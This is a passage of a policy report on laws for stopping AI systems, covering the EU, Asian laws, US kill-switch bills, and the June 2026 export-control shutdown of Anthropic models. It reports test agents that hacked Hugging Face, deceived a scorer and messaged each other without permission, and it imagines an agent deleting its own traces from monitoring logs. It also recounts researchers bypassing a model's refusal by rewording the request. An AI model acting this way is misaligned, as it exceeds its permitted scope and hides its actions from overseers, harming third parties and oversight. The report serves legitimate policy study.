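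Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. Operators must monitor and respond to safety accidents, and providers of "high-impact" AI must assign people to oversee it. Both duties presuppose that the system can be stopped, but the Act does not require this. It mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a provision on funding research into how to implement it.

**Vietnam.** Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws he surveys in assigning responsibility. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, while deployers and users must record and report what happened. The state agency can require suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company's own efforts to fail, whereas a national authority in the EU normally has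 to let the operator try to fix the problem first.

The weakness is that a serious incident must already have occurred. A transitional rule, Article 35, lets the authority suspend or terminate a system because it poses a risk of serious harm. But the rule covers only systems that were running before the law took effect, and only until their deadline to comply. That deadline is March 2027 for most systems and September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. Vietnam's broadest preventive power therefore seems to be temporary.

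China's 2023 measures deal mainly with illegal content. A provider that finds such content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Except in serious cases, regulators can ordinarily suspend the service only after warnings and an order to correct. The 2026 measures, which took effect in July, cover services that imitate human interaction. They have a broader trigger, requiring a provider that discovers a "major security threat" to limit the service's functions or stop the service.

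The 2026 measures also require the provider to store the relevant records when it stops a system. No other law in the survey specifies what a company must preserve in that case. The provider must also plan for the security of a permanent shutdown and tell users before the service ends. The fines are small for a large technology company, so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat.

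### What American states require instead

The two main state laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers that fail to report face a civil penalty, but neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model.

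California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police. The laws leave open what that authority should then do. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, whom Perez cites, argue that such reports may go to state agencies with limited powers, and that states may lack the expertise to respond to a serious loss of control.

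The definition also excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's July tests were designed to elicit hacking, so it is arguable whether the exception covers agents that deceived the scorer and exchanged messages without permission. A developer could also deny that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The reporting duty is better defined than most of the stop provisions abroad, but it still leaves the developer to judge first whether an incident must be reported.

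Twelve states have passed a total of thirteen companion-chatbot statutes. These require the operator to make clear that the chatbot is not a person and to direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid the operator to discourage users from taking a break. None of the thirteen statutes requires the operator to end the conversation.

### What binding law adds, and what it leaves open

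The argument for binding law is that a company cannot drop legal duties when they become inconvenient. A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, but it still faces a fine if it ignores a request made under Article 93. Law can also give a power to someone with no commercial interest in keeping the system running, as Korea's and Vietnam's laws do.

A democratic mandate is a more complicated advantage. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act, and Vietnam's National Assembly adopted its law. China's measures are just as binding, but the Cyberspace Administration and other government departments issued them, not a legislature. Legislators can also delay the duties they impose. The EU's legislators postponed the stop-button requirement by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for those built into products,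 partly because they had made compliance depend on technical standards that were not ready.

These laws are strongest on who must act and who may give an order, and much weaker on how to carry out a stop. Perez finds no law in force that covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for stopping at several points at once. If a company halts the model but leaves the agent's program running, it is unclear whether the system has reached the "safe state" that the EU requires.

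Checking that a system has stopped gets even less attention. When something goes wrong with a high-risk system, the AI Act says the deployer must inform the provider and the authority, and the provider must inform its other customers, but none of them has to confirm the shutdown. Providers have up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died, and two for a few of the most serious kinds.

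Legal responsibility can also shift away from the company with technical control. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider under the Act, even though the original developer may still be running the underlying model. The developer must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access for showing compliance, but the Act does not mention an emergency stop as part of this help. The two companies could cover that by contract in advance.

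Perez's broadest criticism is that AI law relies on what companies choose to disclose. Aviation and rail regulators also depend on information from industry, he argues, but they have compulsory incident reporting and independent investigators, and the AI laws provide for nothing comparable. This slightly overstates the problem for general-purpose models in the EU. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from a provider by a set deadline, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. These powers might have produced evidence that an outside investigator working on OpenAI's terms could not get. Perez's criticism does hold for ordinary users. Anyone may report an infringement of the Act to a national authority, but the authority only has to take the report into account.

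None of the laws Perez surveyed specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need. Article 93 comes closest, because it lets the Commission close a case once a company has accepted binding commitments. But those commitments are a way to avoid a withdrawal, and the article has no procedure for reversing one.

Regulators have had little time to use these powers. Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, Vietnam's law in March, China's newer measures in July and the EU's powers in August. Perez points out that neither of the best-known stops of 2026 was made under a law written for AI. The US government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and Hugging Face relied on its own defences in July.

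Courts, too, have mostly applied older law. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident data, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims, and 13 on private law, such as contract. In 2020, for example, an Italian court held that Deliveroo's system for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change. The court could act because rules against discrimination apply whether a manager or an algorithm does the ranking. When a general-purpose model causes harm outside an established field of law, a judge has less law to apply.

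## What would the kill switch bills in the United States and Britain add?

Two bills in Congress would require American developers to keep the ability to stop their most capable models. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a stop. No current federal law written for AI grants that power. Neither bill is law. Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, but the governor vetoed it.

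### California's vetoed duty

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant halting the training run, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. The developer would also have had to write down in advance the conditions under which it would shut the model down. OpenAI seems to have lacked an agreed trigger of that kind in July 2026.

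Under the bill, a developer carrying out a full shutdown would have had to take into account the disruption it might cause to critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. But no official could have ordered a shutdown directly, and the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

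Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security while imposing strict duties on even the basic uses of a large model. He also wanted the rules to reflect where a system is deployed and whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The veto also blocked the bill's shutdown duty, although none of these objections was to being able to stop a model. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown duty.

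### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill gives most of the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

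The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that, so it could respond if Newsom's objection to size thresholds proved right.

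If "such technology" in the revenue test means each model separately, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so even the largest developer would owe no duties for it until January 2028. Developers often replace their leading models within months, so some might never come under the law. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and CISA could fix it by counting revenue across a developer's models.

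A covered company would have to maintain the stops described earlier, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. CISA must issue that requirement within 90 days but has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so the requirement could come before the standards. The bill does not schedule any tests. CISA could add them by rule, but the bill itself requires a check only after an emergency order.

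Homeland Security could give such an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no harm. They occur when a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or enters a loss-of-control scenario. Officials could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but not on a prediction alone. In a statement included in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the bill as letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill's text mentions credible risk only in the framework of graduated measures that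 CISA must consider requiring companies to be able to take.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it might only slow the service or suspend certain users. The bill then sets this timetable.

| When | Who acts | What happens |
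|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days of learning of an incident | The company | Reports it to Homeland Security |
| As soon as practicable after an order | The company | Carries it out, preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users and confirms compliance |
| After the confirmation | Homeland Security | Verifies compliance by audit, operating data, inspection or other forensic review |
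| Within 48 hours of the order | The company | May ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | Homeland Security | Decides; if it fails to, the request is refused |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company | May ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The second and third rows go further than the EU's AI Act, which does not require confirmation of a stop. But the bill handles restarting no better than the laws in force abroad. An order has no expiry date, and officials do not have to review it once the danger has passed. A company that had fixed the fault would have to persuade the department to lift the order, or else win in court.

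Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A minor breach or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. Homeland Security could also subpoena documents and testimony, and ask the attorney general to sue if it believed a violation was about to occur.

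### Would it have applied in July?

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack. But a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws), and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Anadolu Agency doubted that the attack would have triggered the law, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reached much the same conclusion. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model that most of the agents used.

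The sponsors could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face, and that some of the agents ran on a public model. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole exercise. Even if OpenAI lost that argument, it learned of its own role only after the attack was over and would then have had 15 days to report.

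The release also says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass one model's safeguards. A dangerous capability is not in itself a covered incident, and researchers probing for weaknesses may well be doing structured testing. The bill would give the government a clearer procedure for stopping a model, but that procedure might not have applied to either of the cases that prompted the bill.

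### Three invented firms

To judge the thresholds, suppose three companies each have a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Alder and Birch run theirs as hosted services. Cedar publishes its model's weights, runs no hosted service, and earns its money from support contracts.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $300 million | $150 million | $200 million |
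| Last year's revenue from the model | $2 billion | $400 million | $700 million |
| How customers get it | Hosted service | Hosted service | Download of the weights |
| Covered by the bill? | Yes | No | Probably not |

If an agent running on Alder's model started deleting evidence of its own actions from a customer's monitoring logs, that would count as concealment, and Alder would have 15 days to report it. Homeland Security might order Alder to disable the model's use of outside tools but leave the ordinary chat service running. Alder would have to comply while it appealed. If it defied the order for ten days, the fine could reach $200 million.

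If the same thing happened at Birch, the bill would not require the company to report it or even to be able to stop the model, and officials could not use the emergency power. Birch's agent may be as dangerous as Alder's. The revenue threshold spares smaller companies the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. If Birch's revenue passed $500 million during 2027, its duties would begin in 2028.

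Whether the bill covers Cedar depends on how its customers get the model. Offering a file for download doesn't seem to count as a hosted service or programming interface. Lieu says in an interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). An order to Cedar would achieve little in any case, because Cedar cannot shut down the copies others have downloaded. But a cloud company that ran Cedar's model for customers and earned $500 million from it would meet every test in the bill. Officials could make that company stop its own copy, though all the other copies would keep running.

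When CISA revises the definitions, it must consider how developers release their weights, so it might try to cover Cedar in a later rule. CISA would then have to explain how Cedar could comply.

### Kennedy's emergency button

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to provide a kill switch, but the developer would decide when to use it, according to A News. It resembles SB 1047 in that respect. The bill addresses the worry that a developer might have no way to stop its own model, and it creates no federal shutdown power that a government could misuse. But OpenAI had the means to stop its tests in July, so a law that required only the means would have changed nothing in that case.

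On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might, in the worst case, escape effective human control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying that Congress should understand the technology better first and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, which Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy conceded his bill was imperfect but thought lawmakers would otherwise never act.

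Paul's point about scope applies less to the Lieu bill, whose thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. But the bill also covers products that incorporate a frontier model, so a prescription service built on one could qualify if it earned $500 million a year. Switching it off could harm patients. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules.

The day before Kennedy's defeat, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect his bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's AI safety bill to advance. Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, has sponsored a House version of Kennedy's bill.

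The Lieu bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. If that fails, the bill lapses on 3 January 2027 and he will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position by then, because Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post there. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Democrats also have not settled who will lead on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel that might take over some of their work.

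### Britain and the data centre

The British proposal concerns stopping a system at a different point, by shutting down its data centre. It is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to bring data centres, among others, under the UK's network security rules. As introduced, the bill also let ministers give directions to regulated firms when a threat to the security of their systems endangered the country. That wording fits an attack on a data centre better than a dangerous AI system inside one, because an agent could be running where its operator put it, on a network that nobody had compromised.

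A power over data centres would fill one of the gaps that Perez found in existing law. It would apply regardless of how much the developer earned or how it released the model, so it could cover Birch's service and any copy of Cedar's model running in a British data centre.

Shutting down a data centre is also the least precise of these stops. The data centre may serve hospitals and banks along with the customer whose agent has gone wrong, and they would lose service too. An operator that could isolate one customer's machines, as SB 1047 would have required, could avoid much of that damage. Someone must also know which building to shut, and Hugging Face did not know this in July. A British order also would not stop a model running in Virginia from serving users in Manchester.

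### Whether to legislate at all

Supporters of the Lieu bill make two separate arguments. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut a system down when it malfunctions or escapes control. Lieu adds that the government needs "clear authority and process" to order a shutdown. The first argument would justify Kennedy's bill as well, and only the second is a reason to give Homeland Security that power. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this is little evidence about who should give the order.

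Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers that their rivals can't. If he is right, developers have a reason to build this ability without a law. The stronger case for a legal requirement is that a runaway agent may harm people who are not its developer's customers. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

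Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and the July dates support this. He mainly warns that companies would meet a legal minimum and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety", and that the public would trust "a sort of false baseline of safety". Newsom had raised a similar fear in his veto message.

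This bill does carry the danger, because it requires a capability but no practice in using it. A company could satisfy an inspector with a documented procedure that fails when it is needed, but that is a reason to add tests. Thierer's argument also assumes that competition is already pushing developers well above any minimum the law would set, and there was little sign of that in July. OpenAI faced no federal shutdown standard, and it chose to resume testing within days of a serious warning.

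Thierer also played down the breach, saying that by most accounts the system had done what someone told it to do. He said this before investigators from METR and Redwood reported that many of the agents knew the attack was outside their task.

Thierer argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. But the bill could cover a Chinese firm that offers a hosted model, though Homeland Security would struggle to enforce an order against servers in China. Thierer also compares AI with commercial drones, where he blames years of approvals for leaving the United States behind. The comparison is loose, because the bill would not require approval before a model's release.

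His last objection, a constitutional one, is that a mandatory switch over a communications technology could threaten free speech. Reason notes that similar fears helped end a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". The bill's safeguards against abuse are the listed triggers, the proportionality rule and, after the system has gone down, a report to Congress and review by a court.

### Federal or state law

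Americans also disagree about whether a national AI law should displace state ones (preemption). The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause displacing state AI rules, so a state could still add a shutdown duty that did not conflict with the federal one. The bill would, however, exempt companies' confidential submissions from state disclosure laws.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws were much broader. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission issued a draft statement that federal regulation overrides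 laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the year's main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

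Federal pressure alone can be enough to stop a state bill. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

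The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have displaced state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as Lieu's bill, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

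That list does not include shutdown, so on its face the FRONTIER Act would let a state require a kill switch. But it might prevent the state from requiring an outside audit of whether the switch works, or a report when it fails. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws survive. She has not released the text. Lieu also wants a floor and says he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling.

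The two sides met at a panel in Washington on 1 December, which Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. He cited laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states can test different approaches.

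Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which seems right for shutdown orders. A hosted model serves every state from the same servers. If Utah ordered a company to shut one down, the company would have to cut off the whole country or reliably identify users in Utah. In June, Anthropic suspended everyone's access because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

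The case for displacing a state requirement that developers have a shutdown capability is much weaker. A developer that builds a working stop to satisfy California has it in the other forty-nine states too, and state requirements would clash only if they specified incompatible stops. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

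## What did the US shutdown order of June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable AI models offline everywhere with a single letter to their developer, Anthropic, which disabled them within hours. The Commerce Department had no kill switch law to use, so it relied on export controls, which are usually used to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The controls lasted eighteen days, and the government and Anthropic negotiated in private to end them. No published rule set out what justified such an order, who would review the evidence or what the company had to do before the models could return.

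### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

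Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, they took open-source code with known weaknesses, planted new ones and asked the model to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

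The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required a licence before any export or transfer of the models to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Miami Herald reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

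Access came back in stages. Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government on which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, would get Mythos 5.

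### Two accounts of the same evidence

Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials and allies said later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the version given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, defended the order at a congressional hearing in July. Anthropic published its first reply on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

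| Point in dispute | The government's side | Anthropic's side | Not public by mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It made a cyber weapon operable (Sacks) | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same | The official risk assessment |
| Did officials ask for a fix first? | Yes, and Anthropic refused (Sacks) | They never genuinely asked for cooperation | A record of contacts before the letter |
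| Who judged the evidence? | The government made its own assessment (Kessler) | Officials offered only verbal evidence | Who carried out the assessment, and how |
| Why did the models return? | Anthropic had addressed the risks (Lutnick) | A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments |

Anthropic has the better-documented case on the first point. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders also supported its position. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to read the Amazon paper, concluded that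 the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the original and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

But the bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. Still, the theory fits Lutnick's later letters, which mention "diversion risks", a term for technology ending up with the wrong user. Outsiders can't judge whether the order was proportionate without knowing which danger it was meant to address.

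### Was using the model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The department had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

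Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

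The harder legal question is whether letting someone chat with a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A copy of the weights would probably qualify, but Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the weights or source code. In 2016 the export bureau took the view that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

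Commerce could reply that enough answers reveal the model. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. It is hard to see why distillation should make a conversation a release when the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing ordinary software one.

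Rozenshtein offers Commerce another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might help someone build hacking tools. That could justify controls on particular outputs, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Rozenshtein still finds the authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which favours the sceptics because the bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access.

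No court had settled the question when the models returned. Anthropic did not sue, but Legion Legaltech, a company with staff in Canada who lost access, did so on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a ruling.

### What Executive Order 14,409 allows

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that seemed to set out a different approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

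Executive Order 14,409 does not create a shutdown power. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. The R Street Institute therefore describes the June letter to Anthropic as the very regime the order disclaimed. That is a fair comment on policy, but it overstates the law. The clause says only that this order grants no licensing power, and another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have. The order therefore did not prohibit the letter, although it did not authorise it either.

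The voluntary process and the government's power to issue orders work together. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process. By then OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. But Anthropic had already cooperated by giving the government early access to Fable 5, and a person close to the company told reporters that officials had approved the model's release. The order still came three days after launch, so a developer could reasonably conclude that taking part offers no protection against one.

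The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to the opposite weakness, which is that the order does nothing to fill the gap in the government's knowledge when a developer declines to take part in testing. Congress would have to decide whether to make testing compulsory.

### How the order handled the five tasks

No law required Anthropic to be able to shut down the models. It could do so because it hosted them and could cut access through its own services and the cloud companies that resold them.

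Lutnick's order, however, barred foreigners, and Anthropic could not distinguish them from Americans. Better software would have solved only part of this problem. As R Street notes, users can disguise their location, and nothing in the directive prevented an American from passing answers to a foreigner. Anthropic's eventual remedy was much narrower, a classifier trained to block the reported technique, which also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. The classifier did not exist on 12 June, so officials who believed the danger was immediate had only blunt options that night.

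The government had not published a trigger for the shutdown, and Hoefer describes two it could have used. Under an incremental test, officials ask whether a model gives an adversary something new. The June evidence looks weak on that test, since eight other models could write the same exploit. Under a capability test, officials ask only whether the model has the dangerous ability. This makes the order easier to defend, but GPT-5.5 and other models that Commerce left alone would also meet the test.

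The government's best answer is that the bypass mattered because the safeguards were holding back the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Officials might treat a small bypass as a warning of a larger one. However, testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a bypass that would unlock the model's hacking abilities generally and had not found one.

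Checking that the models were off was easy because customers could see it. CAISI's tests of the safeguards were more useful for deciding whether to turn the models back on, but nobody outside the negotiations knew what result would be good enough. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria would restore access, on what timetable, and who in the administration would decide.

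Lutnick's letter of 30 June left those matters open for the next case. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

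### Who bore the cost

Critics argue that the order mainly hurt people trying to protect computer systems. Rostoum points out that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that the request to fix faulty code was an example of this work. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, while an attacker could use another model of similar ability. This objection is strong if Anthropic is right about what other models can do, but weaker if officials had evidence that an adversary was already using Mythos.

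Users abroad lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes allies who were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Trump's administration had Anthropic cut off allied governments without warning, although a week before the letter he had signed a memorandum directing agencies to ensure that no company could disable AI used in US national security missions without the government's knowledge and approval.

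Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such orders push foreign customers towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A company can't train a frontier model overnight, so the order can only have affected how Z.ai advertised it. They also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order. It is reasonable to argue that buyers will want a model nobody can switch off, but these figures don't measure the order's effect.

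Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If that lets the company identify foreign users, a future order could cut off only them. Such a shutdown would be more precise, and also easier for a US government to impose because fewer voters would notice.

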